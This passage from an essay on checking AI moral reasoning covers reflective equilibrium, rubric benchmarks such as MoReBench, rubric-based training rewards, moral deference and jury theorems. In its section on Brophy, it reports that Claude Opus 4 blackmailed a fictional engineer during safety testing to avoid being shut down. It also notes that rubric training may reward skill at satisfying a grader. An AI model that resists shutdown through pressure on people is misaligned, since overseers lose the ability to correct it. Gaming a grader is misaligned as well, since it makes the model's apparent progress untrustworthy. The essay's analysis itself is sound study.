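| Never kill | a | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.978 |
| Never kill, plus a | none | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.996 |

With the paper's weights, the two simple theories tie for first place. If faithfulness is weighted 0.55 and systematicity 0.10, the theory that keeps all three judgements comes first. No other combination of commitments and theory scores higher under either set of weights.

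The model also has rules for getting from the starting judgements to an equilibrium. The agent chooses the best theory for its current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats until nothing changes. With the paper's weights, the agent first chooses "never kill, plus a", which fits all three judgements, and then accepts "never kill" as a commitment too. On the next round, it removes a from the theory, because doing so gains 0.022 in systematicity and loses only 0.014 in account. This leaves the agent with a commitment that the theory doesn't cover. It drops that commitment, which regains the 0.014 and lowers faithfulness by only 0.004. The agent ends with "never kill" and no opinion on whether the doctor should treat the five.

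The agent gave up a good judgement because simplicity had a high weight, not because any of those steps provided evidence about emergency rooms. "Fewest deaths", which allows the doctor to kill the healthy man, scores just as well, although the process doesn't reach it from this starting point. The example is deliberately crude. For instance, it treats all the starting judgements as equally firm, and Beisbart and colleagues point out that the model could give firmer commitments more weight. But somebody would then have to specify how firm each commitment is.

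The model does give sensible results in the paper's own examples. In one, an agent starts with four commitments, two of which contradict each other. Three of the four follow from a single principle, so the agent keeps those and drops the fourth. A consistency check alone couldn't have determined which of the two conflicting commitments to drop. Beisbart and colleagues also prove that the process always ends and that the score never falls along the way. When they ran it from 500 random starting points, it reached the highest available score in 95% of cases. These results show that the method is coherent enough to program, but not that a moral view with a high score is correct.

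Nobody has settled what the weights should be. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that they might be part of the method, vary with the topic or be left to the agent. Leaving them to the agent would be awkward for a verifier, because the agent being checked would decide how strict the check is.

### Bad starting points and rival equilibria

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that firmly believing something doesn't make it credible. He argued that making our starting judgements coherent doesn't make them credible either, unless some of them are credible for a reason other than their fit with the rest. Peter Singer added that many moral intuitions probably come from abandoned religions, odd views about sex, or customs that once helped a group survive.

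Knight replies that a judgement made without haste, fear or self-interest is at least weak evidence, because removing distortions is more likely to bring people closer to the truth than to take them further away. This is reasonable, but it gives such judgements only a little initial support, and Knight accepts that other evidence can easily override it. Knight's second and more important point is that the wide version of the method exposes prejudice. It requires people to find out how others judge the same cases, explain the differences, and seek out experiences that might correct for their upbringing. Knight's example is a white middle-class man who watches a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. If he then realises that he holds some view only because of where he grew up, he can drop it.

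This works when the prejudiced person also has beliefs that count against the prejudice. It is less clear that reflection alone helps much. Knight's encyclopedia entry cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that the order and wording of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders of the method can add that finding to their background theories and compensate, for instance by considering cases in several orders. Singer objects that such replies make the method nearly empty, since it can accommodate any criticism. T. M. Scanlon, a philosopher at Harvard, largely accepts this but denies that it is a fault. He says the method still forbids declaring a class of judgements justified, or excluding one, before the comparison begins.

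Another objection is that people can reach different equilibria. The two simple theories about the doctors are both equilibria by the model's standard. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community in which every agent was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

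Rawls accepted from the start that there might be no unique equilibrium, even for one person. Scanlon argues that two equally well justified equilibria would support pluralism, and that the judgement that they are equally justified is as objective as any other. That may be enough for a theory of justification, but a verifier must do more. If "report the colleague" belongs to one equilibrium and "keep quiet" to another, both answers pass. The warehouse worker would learn that each is defensible, and could still rule out an answer that belongs to no equilibrium.

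### Kelly and McGrath's killer

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) raised a more disturbing objection. Suppose somebody who is calm, well informed and has nothing to gain judges that killing people at random is morally required. That judgement passes Rawls's filter. If they hold it firmly enough, they can follow the method without making a mistake, revise everything that conflicts with the judgement, and reach an equilibrium in which they still hold it.

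One response is to tighten the filter so that it excludes unjustified beliefs, whatever state of mind produced them. Defenders of reflective equilibrium mostly reject this, because the method itself is supposed to determine which beliefs are justified. A developer who filtered a model's judgements this way would run into Cummins's problem again, since they would need to know in advance which judgements were justified.

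Knight's encyclopedia entry draws a comparison with science. A researcher with an unshakeable belief in creationism may go through the motions of scientific work and still reach absurd conclusions, and nobody blames scientific method for that. The comparison is fair but limited, because the creationist has to explain away fossils that other people can dig up and date. The killer has to explain away only other people's moral judgements, and may dismiss them all as squeamishness, however many there are.

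Scanlon replies that reaching an equilibrium does not automatically justify anything. Someone can accept that the killer searched conscientiously and still hold that the resulting principles are unjustified. When two people reach different equilibria, he recommends retracing their reasoning to see whether they started from different judgements, considered different principles or made different revisions. Wherever they differed, they can ask which of them chose better.

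This is a sensible way to handle disagreement, and it avoids the conclusion that the killer's views are justified. But it also means that reaching equilibrium doesn't certify a moral view. Anyone who concludes that the killer went wrong at the first fork does so because random killing is obviously wrong, which is itself a moral judgement. By contrast, a mathematician can't reject a proof in Lean because they dislike the theorem. Reflective equilibrium is better understood as an orderly way to check moral judgements against one another. It can expose a mistake when most of the other judgements are sound, as they are for nearly everyone who considers random killing.

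### Brophy's proposal for language models

Brophy argues that AI developers are already doing something like reflective equilibrium without knowing it. The raw text from which a model first learns corresponds to unfiltered moral reactions, full of bias and contradiction. The good example answers that people write or choose, and human raters' rankings of answers, correspond to considered judgements. The model's trained behaviour corresponds to moral principles. Background theories include ethical theories, the law, scientific knowledge and the model's "constitution", a written set of principles that developers use in training. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using such principles, and is then trained further to favour the answers that an AI critic prefers.

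The parallel is loose in places. Brophy's mapping lists constitutional principles both as moral principles and as background theories, although Daniels wanted the two to have separate support. Raters' rankings also may not qualify as "considered judgements", because raters can be tired, rushed or unaware of relevant facts, and Rawls wanted to exclude judgements made under those conditions.

The more useful part of the proposal concerns what developers don't yet do. As Brophy describes Constitutional AI, the principles correct the model's answers, but the answers don't correct the principles. In reflective equilibrium, revision has to run both ways. Brophy proposes four stages:

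1. Developers draft a constitution from experts' advice, public consultation and existing legal and ethical documents.
2. People with different interests judge how an AI should behave in particular scenarios, and developers compare those judgements with the draft.
3. Developers test the principles and the judgements against ethical theories, law, psychology and evidence about social effects.
4. Where these conflict, developers revise whichever part seems weakest, including the constitution.

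Suppose a draft constitution includes the rule "never advise anyone to break a confidence". In the second stage, people consider a worker who has promised to keep quiet about a colleague's fake brake checks, and nearly all of them think the worker should report the colleague. The developers could keep the rule and overrule this judgement, but they would more likely add an exception for serious danger. They would then have to check what else the exception allows.

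Brophy also suggests software that scores how well a model's moral answers agree with its constitution and with wider ethical theories. If the score stays low, people review the constitution. The score would mostly measure consistency, so it would have the weaknesses of other consistency checks. Brophy also warns that turning an ethical theory into a number may oversimplify it. Two-way revision carries a further risk. If a model keeps giving biased answers, their conflict with a rule against bias looks just like a conflict caused by a rule that is too strict. Only the human reviewers can tell the two apart, and they need moral judgement to do so.

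Brophy offers an analogy and a plan, but no experiment showing that models trained this way give better moral answers. The main argument for the plan is that good behaviour in ordinary tests isn't enough. During Anthropic's safety testing in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, although it seemed well behaved in normal use. Brophy treats this as a conflict between the model's stated principles and its conduct, which an equilibrium would have to resolve. But the blackmail was easy to recognise as wrong without the method. The method would have been more useful for deciding what the constitution should require when both answers have some merit.

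### Whose judgements go in

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls counts only the views of the reader and the author, and uses other people's opinions to help them clarify their own. A company whose model advises millions of people can't use reflective equilibrium this way. If its staff supply the considered judgements, users get advice that reflects the staff's equilibrium, and Brophy warns that a constitution written by a few developers is likely to be parochial.

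Philosophers have proposed several public versions of the method. In Rawls's later work, people with different religions and philosophies each reach their own equilibrium, and these equilibria may all support the same political principles. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response. Alice Baderin would take only judgements about particular cases from the public and leave the theorising to philosophers. She argues that a philosopher's own judgements tend to follow their principles, so comparing the two is a weak test.

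Baderin's point applies to an AI developer. The rule about confidences will probably influence how the staff who wrote it judge cases, whereas people who have never read the constitution may notice that it gives a terrible answer. Because their judgements don't depend on the principle, they can provide independent grounds for rejecting it, which makes this version a better external check than the developers' own reflection. The result still depends on which members of the public take part, and they could all make the same mistake.

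### Whether a model gains independence by reflecting

Developers could instead have the model do the reflecting without people, starting from its own moral answers. The philosopher Michael DePaul distinguishes conservative reflective equilibrium, which only removes conflicts among the starting judgements, from a radical version, in which people may change their minds completely. Knight reports DePaul's observation that "perhaps a machine" could do the rest of the conservative version once the starting judgements are fixed.

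When a machine does so, the result still depends on the judgements it starts with, the implications among them and the weights. A language model gets the judgements from training, and probably the implications and weights too. If it learned to give part-time staff less consideration, along with a dozen other attitudes that fit with this, reflection could make the bias more systematic by removing the few judgements that conflicted with it. In the example of the doctors, the judgement that reflection removed was a good one.

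But a model learns from many kinds of writing, and it could use some of them to correct a prejudice it inherited from others. Suppose it learned from everyday writing that the suffering of fish hardly matters, from philosophy that pain is bad whoever feels it, and from biology that fish probably feel pain. Most people who wrote about fishing never put these ideas together. A model that did might conclude, without copying anybody's view of fish, that they deserve more protection than its everyday sources allow. The evidence about pain comes from experiments, so that part of the argument has an external check. The principle that pain is bad whoever feels it has no such check, but people arrived at it while thinking about things other than fish, which gives it some of the separate support that Daniels asked for.

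When a model's general principle conflicts with its everyday view about fish, it could revise the everyday view, or keep it and restrict the principle to mammals. Developers could test how much such choices affect the result by running the process many times from slightly different starting judgements. If small changes lead to opposite conclusions about fish, the equilibrium is poor evidence for either. If nearly all the runs agree, no single starting judgement is responsible for the result, though a bias throughout the training set could still be.

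The radical version also requires new experience. A model can read testimony that was scarce in its training data, such as night workers' accounts of how shifts affect their children, and reconsider its view of what employers owe them. This testimony is new information from outside, but the model relies on what it already learned to judge how much it matters. Brophy thinks that with present systems the designers do the genuine reflecting, and that a model's "equilibrium" is a functional imitation of one. Even if that is too pessimistic about newer models, the objection about independence remains, because a model that understood every argument perfectly would still have started from judgements it acquired in training.

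### What reaching equilibrium would establish

How much an equilibrium proves depends on what moral truth is. Some constructivists might accept wide reflective equilibrium as the procedure that determines moral truth. On that view, an employer would owe night workers extra pay because the people concerned would accept a principle requiring it once they had adjusted all their views to fit together. The equilibrium could not miss any further moral fact, so no check on a moral answer could be better than checking that it belonged to the equilibrium.

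That check would still be difficult to carry out. Nobody has completed a wide equilibrium, so people would be estimating where one would end up. If several are possible, the constructivist has to allow several right answers or add something to the procedure. The equilibrium that matters is also the one that people would reach. A model that works through its own judgements and concludes in favour of extra pay for night work has made a prediction about the outcome of human reflection, which could be wrong. Kelly and McGrath's killer is a problem here too. A constructivist who lets each person's equilibrium determine what is right for that person has to accept that the killer ought to kill. To avoid this, the constructivist must restrict whose equilibrium counts, or which judgements may enter it, and give a reason for the restriction.

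Under stronger forms of moral realism, everybody could complete the procedure perfectly and still be mistaken. Knight argues that realists can still use the method to justify beliefs, while accepting that any belief in equilibrium may be false. David Copp had objected that people's judgements can change when the facts haven't, so a standard based on those judgements can change too. Knight replies that what is reasonable to believe can change while the truth stays the same, as in any inquiry where people make mistakes.

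On this view, equilibrium supports a moral belief only to the extent that true beliefs are more likely than false ones to survive the process. True beliefs plausibly have this advantage when most of the starting judgements are right and the errors are unrelated, because each error will tend to conflict with the other judgements. They lose it when the errors support one another, as they might in a society where law, religion and custom all favoured slavery. A model trained on that society's writing could reach an equilibrium in which slavery was permissible, and further adjustment would not reveal the error.

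## Experts' criteria as an answer key for moral reasoning

Reflective equilibrium works best when most of the starting judgements are sound, and a developer might hope to get sound ones from moral philosophers. They disagree about too many verdicts to supply an ordinary answer key, but two who disagree about whether a worker should report a colleague may still agree that a good answer has to mention the people who could get hurt. A rubric, or weighted list of criteria, records judgements about what a good answer contains, and a program can turn them into a score.

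### How a rubric becomes a score

Suppose a philosopher writes this rubric for the warehouse worker whose colleague signs for brake checks without doing them:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Points out that a faulty forklift could seriously injure someone | +3 |
| Considers what reporting the colleague could cost the worker | +2 |
| Explains how loyalty weighs against the danger | +2 |
| Gives the worker a practical next step | +2 |
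| Advises the worker to fake evidence | −3 |

An answer earns the weight of every positive criterion it meets and, ignoring the minus sign, of every negative criterion it avoids. Its score is:

score = 100 × (weight earned) / (total weight)

The total weight here is 12. An answer that mentions the possible injury and the cost to the worker, and doesn't recommend faking evidence, earns 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 of the 12 points, for a score of 67%. An irrelevant answer, such as one about the weather, still scores 25%, because it earns the 3 points for not recommending faking evidence.

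Two opposite answers can both score 100 if they cover everything on the list, because no criterion concerns which action to choose. One answer is that the worker should go to the safety officer, because the danger outweighs loyalty. The other is that the worker should keep quiet and test the brakes before every shift, because loyalty and the risk of retaliation outweigh the danger that remains.

### A thousand dilemmas

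Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this method on 1,000 moral dilemmas in *MoReBench*, a benchmark they released as a preprint in 2025 and later presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In 59% of the cases, the model advises someone, such as the leader of a Himalayan expedition whose best climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. In the rest, the model itself must decide what to do, for example as a chess tutor whose pupils have come to depend on it.

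The researchers recruited 53 experts, of whom 64% had doctorates and the others had professional experience related to moral philosophy. For each case, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and a second reviewed them, producing 23,018 in all. Negative criteria carry about a tenth of the total weight, so a blank answer would score roughly 10.

A language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, usually by checking whether the answer mentions or explains something. That is much closer to a factual question than whether the advice is right. Two people who marked the same answers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Measured against their decisions, the model had a macro-F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 76% on the group of answers it judged least accurately. GPT-5 scored 77% at about 80 times the cost. These figures measure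 how reliably people and models apply the criteria, and don't show whether a different philosopher would have chosen the same ones.

Chiu and colleagues mainly graded the "thinking traces" that models write before answering. According to their table, 14 models satisfied an average of 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against one another. (The paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%.) For some commercial models, the traces were summaries of the original reasoning. The forum post *Notes on MoReBench* adds that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra do more of their reasoning internally, so their traces will be less informative about how they reach answers.

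The benchmark's best-known finding is that a model's scores in mathematics, code and science don't predict its score on this benchmark. The correlations with four popular benchmarks ranged from −0.245 to 0.216. But with only 14 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Response length also complicates the comparison. Chiu and colleagues found that a smaller model outscored the largest one in all five model families they compared. They suggest that small models write out more of their reasoning and so meet more criteria. After a correction for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. The finding is a reason not to infer good moral reasoning from good mathematics, but it is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated.

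In a smaller set of 150 cases, models had to reason within a named ethical theory. The models did better with Kant's deontology (65.9%) and Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8%) than with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0%) or David Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7%), which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. It is easier to establish an expert's authority here, since anyone can consult Bentham's books. But a high score shows only that a model can apply Bentham's theory, which may be false, just as Isabelle verified only what followed from Gewirth's axioms.

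### A test for favouritism

A rubric that implicitly rewarded one conclusion would be an ordinary answer key. To test for this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas. One group argued for a randomly assigned conclusion on each dilemma, and another group argued for the opposite. The groups' average scores were similar, at 0.53 and 0.55, which Chiu and colleagues took as a sign that the rubrics don't favour either side.

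The groups' average scores would have been close even if every rubric had heavily favoured one conclusion. Chance decided who defended which conclusion, so each group would have defended the favoured one about half the time. The forklift example shows that a rubric can be neutral, but these averages are little evidence that the philosophers' rubrics were. A better test would measure how far apart the two arguments scored within each case.

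### Giving models the philosophers' task

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores are largely due to how the benchmark asks its questions and grades the answers. The philosophers wrote rubrics listing what a good answer should cover, while the models were only asked to answer. Zhu and Lazar had models also write rubrics, for 100 of the dilemmas, and used GPT-oss-120b to decide whether each human criterion matched a point in the model's rubric.

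| Model | Human criteria captured by the model's rubrics (weighted %) | Score of its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Models can evidently identify many considerations that they leave out of their answers. This isn't much of a fault in an adviser, since going through 23 considerations every time would be tedious.

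The last four rows cast some doubt on the optimistic reading. They cover small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), yet LLaMA 3.1 8B captured more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge, but the measure may instead be too easy. The judge only had to find a match in a list of 20 or more criteria, and a criterion such as "weighs the competing considerations" fits almost any dilemma.

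Zhu and Lazar could have tested this by comparing each human rubric with a model's rubric for a different dilemma. If the rubric for the other dilemma captured 60% of the criteria, 85% would be much less impressive. A second philosopher's rubric for the same dilemma would also have shown how much of one expert's list another expert reproduces. They report neither comparison. They did use a numerical measure of similarity in wording and meaning on all 500 public cases, and only 53.5% of the human concepts had a close match. They point out that this method misses paraphrases, so it probably understates the overlap.

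The percentage also doesn't show which points the models missed. In one dilemma, a music journalist has to decide whether to write an anniversary feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations. GPT-5.4's rubric included consulting an editor and noted that the investigation was unfinished, but it omitted two of the philosopher's points, that the other band members may be blameless and that somebody else might write the feature anyway. Either point could change the journalist's mind, whereas consulting an editor would be sensible advice in almost any newsroom dilemma.

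In 100 cases they had chosen to favour the humans, Zhu and Lazar found 2.26 times as many points that appeared only in the models' rubrics as points that appeared only in the philosophers'. This is partly because the models wrote longer rubrics. In another sample, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per case and the philosophers wrote about 23. The models' extra points were most often about practical wisdom and framing, such as connecting the reasons to the conclusion, while the philosophers' were most often about consequences.

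### Rewriting the criteria

MoReBench's instructions call for criteria that most good answers would meet, rather than criteria tied to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against this rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposed changes, and together they rewrote 44% of the criteria. In one case, somebody is reluctant to take prescribed medication. The original criterion required an answer to explain that refusing would leave the therapist with "an unclear path forward". Under the new one, an answer should give the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options. After the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and nearly all of the gain came from the rewritten criteria.

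Zhu and Lazar make a good case that some of the original wording was unfair. In 5,181 pairs where a human criterion and a model's criterion made nearly the same point, answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4%. In one case, a student wants to bring a German shepherd to college. The philosopher's criterion was whether the answer "honestly assesses" if a small dormitory room is "suitable and humane". GPT-5.4's answer failed this but passed a criterion that required it only to consider the dog's welfare and the suitability of campus life. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, similarly attribute much of twelve models' low scores on another benchmark to output format and how the task was framed.

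But a vaguer criterion is easier to meet whether or not anything was wrong with the original. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the new rubrics barely distinguish them. The 44% figure also depends on who applies the rule. When three language models judged the criteria for 100 cases, they unanimously found only 23.8% of the human-written criteria too specific. They were also more likely to approve model-written criteria, which could mean that models follow the instructions better or that the judges are biased toward models' style.

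Zhu and Lazar remark that nobody can tell whether 60% is a good score unless people do the same analysis. The experts' short arguments on just 30 dilemmas provide a rough comparison. They scored 0.53 and 0.55, little more than half marks on the scale that Chiu and colleagues describe. If philosophers writing as well as they can in 500 words earn about half the marks, a score of 70 is not enough to conclude that a model reasons badly.

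A more serious limit is that the dilemmas are already written up, with most of the relevant facts selected. *Discerning What Matters* compared six models with non-experts and professional philosophers. According to MINT Lab's review of the field, *Language Model Moral Competence*, the models generally did better than the non-experts on standard written cases, but several did significantly worse than people when the morally relevant facts were scattered among irrelevant ones. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current ones may do better. The harder task is closer to what the warehouse worker faces, because the worker had to pick out the facts about the colleague, the brakes and the duty without a written summary.

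### Rubrics as a training reward

Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, an article for the company Scale about the benchmark, proposed training models on the rubrics. In March 2026 Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, did so with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They adapted reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and used this formula:

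r = (positive weight met / total positive weight) − (negative weight triggered / total negative weight)

Under the forklift rubric, an answer that mentions only the possible injury and the cost to the worker earns 5/9, or about 0.56. If it also recommends faking evidence, the reward falls to −0.44. Because the formula scales positive and negative criteria separately, an answer that meets the only negative criterion on a list always loses a full point, even if the expert gave that criterion a weight of just −1.

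Marking every training answer with GPT-5 would have been too expensive, so Zhang and colleagues had it mark sample answers and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to copy its decisions. The small model's decisions matched GPT-5's 87% of the time on the general dilemmas and 69% on those tied to a theory. With the most successful training method, the Qwen model's score on the general dilemmas rose from 0.37 to 0.67 and the Llama model's from 0.44 to 0.69.

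In DeepSeek's mathematics training, a "verifiable" reward meant that the model's result matched the known one, but here it means that a program can calculate the reward from explicit criteria. A philosopher chose the criteria, GPT-5 decided whether sample answers met them, and a much smaller model learned to imitate GPT-5's decisions. Nothing in this process tested whether the advice was right. If the smaller model also graded the final answers, part of the improvement may be skill at satisfying that grader.

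Zhang and colleagues expected moral training to need an algorithm that preserves a variety of good answers, because moral questions seem to allow several. But FlowRL, which is designed to do this, did worse than the best conventional method. High-scoring moral answers also resembled one another more than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems did. The researchers conclude that this kind of training doesn't inherently need diversity.

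The rubrics may explain the result. A reward for mathematics usually depends only on the final answer, so different solutions can earn full marks. Under a rubric, an answer must make the same twenty-odd points as every other answer that earns full marks, so these answers will look alike even if they recommend opposite things. The experiment therefore shows that one way of scoring moral answers favours similar ones, but not that good moral answers are similar.

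### What certifies the experts

Whether the benchmark measures good reasoning or familiarity with 53 people's habits depends on why their criteria deserve trust. Most of them have doctorates, which show that other philosophers thought well of their work. A chemist's doctorate also depends on colleagues' opinions, but the chemist's reactions have to work too. Similarly, people who can't follow a weather forecaster's equations can still check the forecast against the next day's weather.

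The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls the difficulty of finding anything similar in ethics the credentials problem. Moral experts may exist, but the people who need them can't identify them. To check a supposed expert's answers to hard moral questions, they would have to know the answers already, and then they wouldn't need an expert. Cummins described much the same problem for intuitions.

Rubrics avoid part of the problem, because recognising a relevant consideration is often easier than coming up with it. A reader of the philosopher's rubric for the music journalist can see that the rest of the band may be blameless, and that this matters, without trusting the philosopher. This helps less with the weights, because whether a consideration deserves +3 or +1 is harder to judge, and it doesn't help at all with something that every expert left out. Handoko and colleagues acknowledge that the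 experts came mostly from Western countries. If those experts tended to overlook what adults owe their elderly parents, for example, hundreds of rubrics could omit this duty, and a model that mentioned it would earn nothing for doing so.

### Deferring to an expert

Suppose the philosophers' credentials were beyond doubt. Taking their word for a moral conclusion would still seem odd in a way that taking a geographer's word for the location of a city does not. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, turned this oddity into a challenge for moral realism. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, set out the argument as follows:

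1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not be suspicious.
3. Deferring to them does seem suspicious.
4. So moral realism is false.

In their example, Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because Sarah, who knows geography, told him so, and nobody objects. John believes that eating meat is permissible only because Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, told him so, and relying on her in this way seems wrong. If there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, some people should be better than others at finding them, and John should be able to rely on those people as Luc relies on Sarah.

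McGrath's argument concerns only what she calls pure moral deference, in which both people know the same non-moral facts and are equally able to think clearly about them. There is nothing odd about deferring to someone who knows more facts or is less biased. For example, someone might ask a friend in the charity sector which charity saves the most lives per dollar, or a teacher who is angry with a student might let a colleague suggest the grade.

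Davia and Palmira's answer starts from that restriction. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally thoughtful, intelligent and free from bias. Nobody should completely replace their own judgement with a peer's, whatever the subject. If Luc and Sarah had studied the same map equally carefully, it would be strange for Luc to drop his own view of where Tartu is just because hers was different. So John's deference is suspicious because Stephanie is no more of an expert than he is, and that doesn't imply that there are no moral facts.

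The answer depends on counting two people as equally informed if they know the same non-moral facts. A realist might say that Stephanie also grasps the moral facts better. But as Davia and Palmira point out, someone who uses the puzzle against realism can't say this without admitting that moral facts exist. They deny only that pure cases of deference involve moral experts, not that such experts exist.

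McGrath suggested that people want to understand why an act is right, and that just taking an expert's word doesn't give them that understanding. Davia and Palmira object that deference seems just as suspicious when it makes no difference to understanding. They imagine someone who knows that a surgeon will erase all memory of the reasoning as soon as the decision is made. That person will end up with no understanding either way, but they think it would still be odd to defer. The case is so far-fetched that intuitions about it are weak evidence, as they partly concede. McGrath's suggestion also fits rubrics fairly well, because a list of considerations, unlike a bare verdict, helps a person understand a choice.

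The philosopher who writes a rubric about the forklifts is usually not the worker's peer, because the philosopher has read more arguments about loyalty, has time to think and doesn't have to share a shift with the colleague. These are good reasons to take the philosopher's list of considerations seriously, even though Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order and wording of dilemmas affect philosophers' judgments too. But once the worker has the same facts and has thought through the same arguments, they are weaker reasons to accept the philosopher's view on whether the danger outweighs loyalty. A worker who learns that a model's answer scored 95 can reasonably assume that it left out little that informed people consider relevant. But advice to keep quiet could also have scored 95, so the score is not evidence about whether to report the colleague.

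## Agreement among people as a moral verifier

The philosophers' rubrics can score an answer without settling whether the warehouse worker should report the colleague. A developer who wants the model to give a definite answer could put the case to 1,000 warehouse workers and adopt the majority's view. Suppose 800 of them would report him. That might be evidence that reporting him is right. It might show only what warehouse workers value, in which case a model that gives the same advice would match the values of the people it advises. Or it might make an employer's rule that staff must report faked checks legitimate, because the people who must follow the rule had a fair say.

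Truth, match and legitimacy do not always occur together. If a company's staff vote by a fair procedure to give every night shift to whoever joined most recently, the vote shows what most of them want and may entitle the employer to introduce the rota, but the rota could still be unfair to the newcomers. A survey is a good external check on match. If a model states that most warehouse workers would keep quiet, counting their answers can prove it wrong. Whether the same count can check a moral claim depends on how well and how independently people judge such questions.

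### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that, in the right conditions, large groups are very reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out what his theorem assumes about a majority vote:

- There are two options, and one of them is correct whatever the voters think.
- Every voter has the same chance of being right, and it is more than 50%.
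- Whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are.

The chance that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

With 101 voters, the same kind of sum covers every possible majority, from 51 right votes to 101:

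Σ (k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

Nobody can tell from the votes alone which of these groups is voting. Voters who are right 60% of the time and voters who are right 40% of the time will both typically split about 61 to 40, the first group in favour of the right answer and the second in favour of the wrong one. So anyone who uses a majority as evidence needs a separate reason to think that people do better than chance on that kind of question. Checking whether they do is the calibration that Cummins thought nobody could carry out for hard moral questions.

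The theorem also requires a correct answer for the votes to track, and non-cognitivists deny that moral questions have one. Constructivists may hold that agreement makes an answer correct if people reach it by a suitable procedure, but a quick poll is hardly such a procedure.

### Voters who grew up together

A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but it doesn't make the votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters usually share evidence, concepts and methods, so anything that misleads one is likely to mislead others.

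Suppose 101 people had the same moral upbringing, which helps them with four questions in five and misleads them on the fifth. Where it helps, each person is right 70% of the time, and where it misleads, 20% of the time. On average each is right 60% of the time, as before:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

But the majority is now right only about 80% of the time, because it almost always gets the misleading questions wrong. Adding a million more people with the same upbringing wouldn't help. A larger majority isn't a sign of a right answer either, since about 80% of people agree on the wrong answer to a misleading question, while only about 70% agree on the right answer to the other questions.

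Dietrich (2008) argued that for this sort of reason Condorcet's conditions are never justified together. The votes may be independent if we consider only the misleading questions, but then each voter does worse than chance. Across all the questions, each voter does better than chance, but the votes aren't independent.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much independence a group has lost. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to panels of language models:

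effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

Here n is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors. In the upbringing example φ is about 0.17, so the 101 people count as fewer than six. If everyone copies one person, φ is 1 and they count as one. (The formula measures how much the share of right votes fluctuates, so putting its result into Condorcet's theorem does not give the majority's accuracy.)

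### When the consensus was wrong

Slavery is the obvious test case for using agreement as evidence of moral truth. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) discusses the philosopher David Killoren's suggestion that, over the whole of history, most people who were as well placed as we are to judge slavery probably found it acceptable. If so, anyone who relied on their majority view would have concluded that slavery was acceptable.

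One reply is that this consensus left out the people it harmed. Sherman points out that most surviving views come from the powerful, who were also the most likely to profit from slavery. People who accepted slavery may have been a minority most of the time. Many who accepted it also believed falsehoods about race, although Killoren notes that others had the same facts as slavery's opponents and still thought it permissible.

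The reply is a good reason to distrust the historical record, but it doesn't make agreement a reliable verifier. Someone has to decide whose views count, and defenders of slavery would have disputed that decision. Counting everyone affected also doesn't protect small groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that until recently the dominant view in the United States and Europe was that homosexuality is morally impure. Gay people are a small minority, so including them all would not have changed the result.

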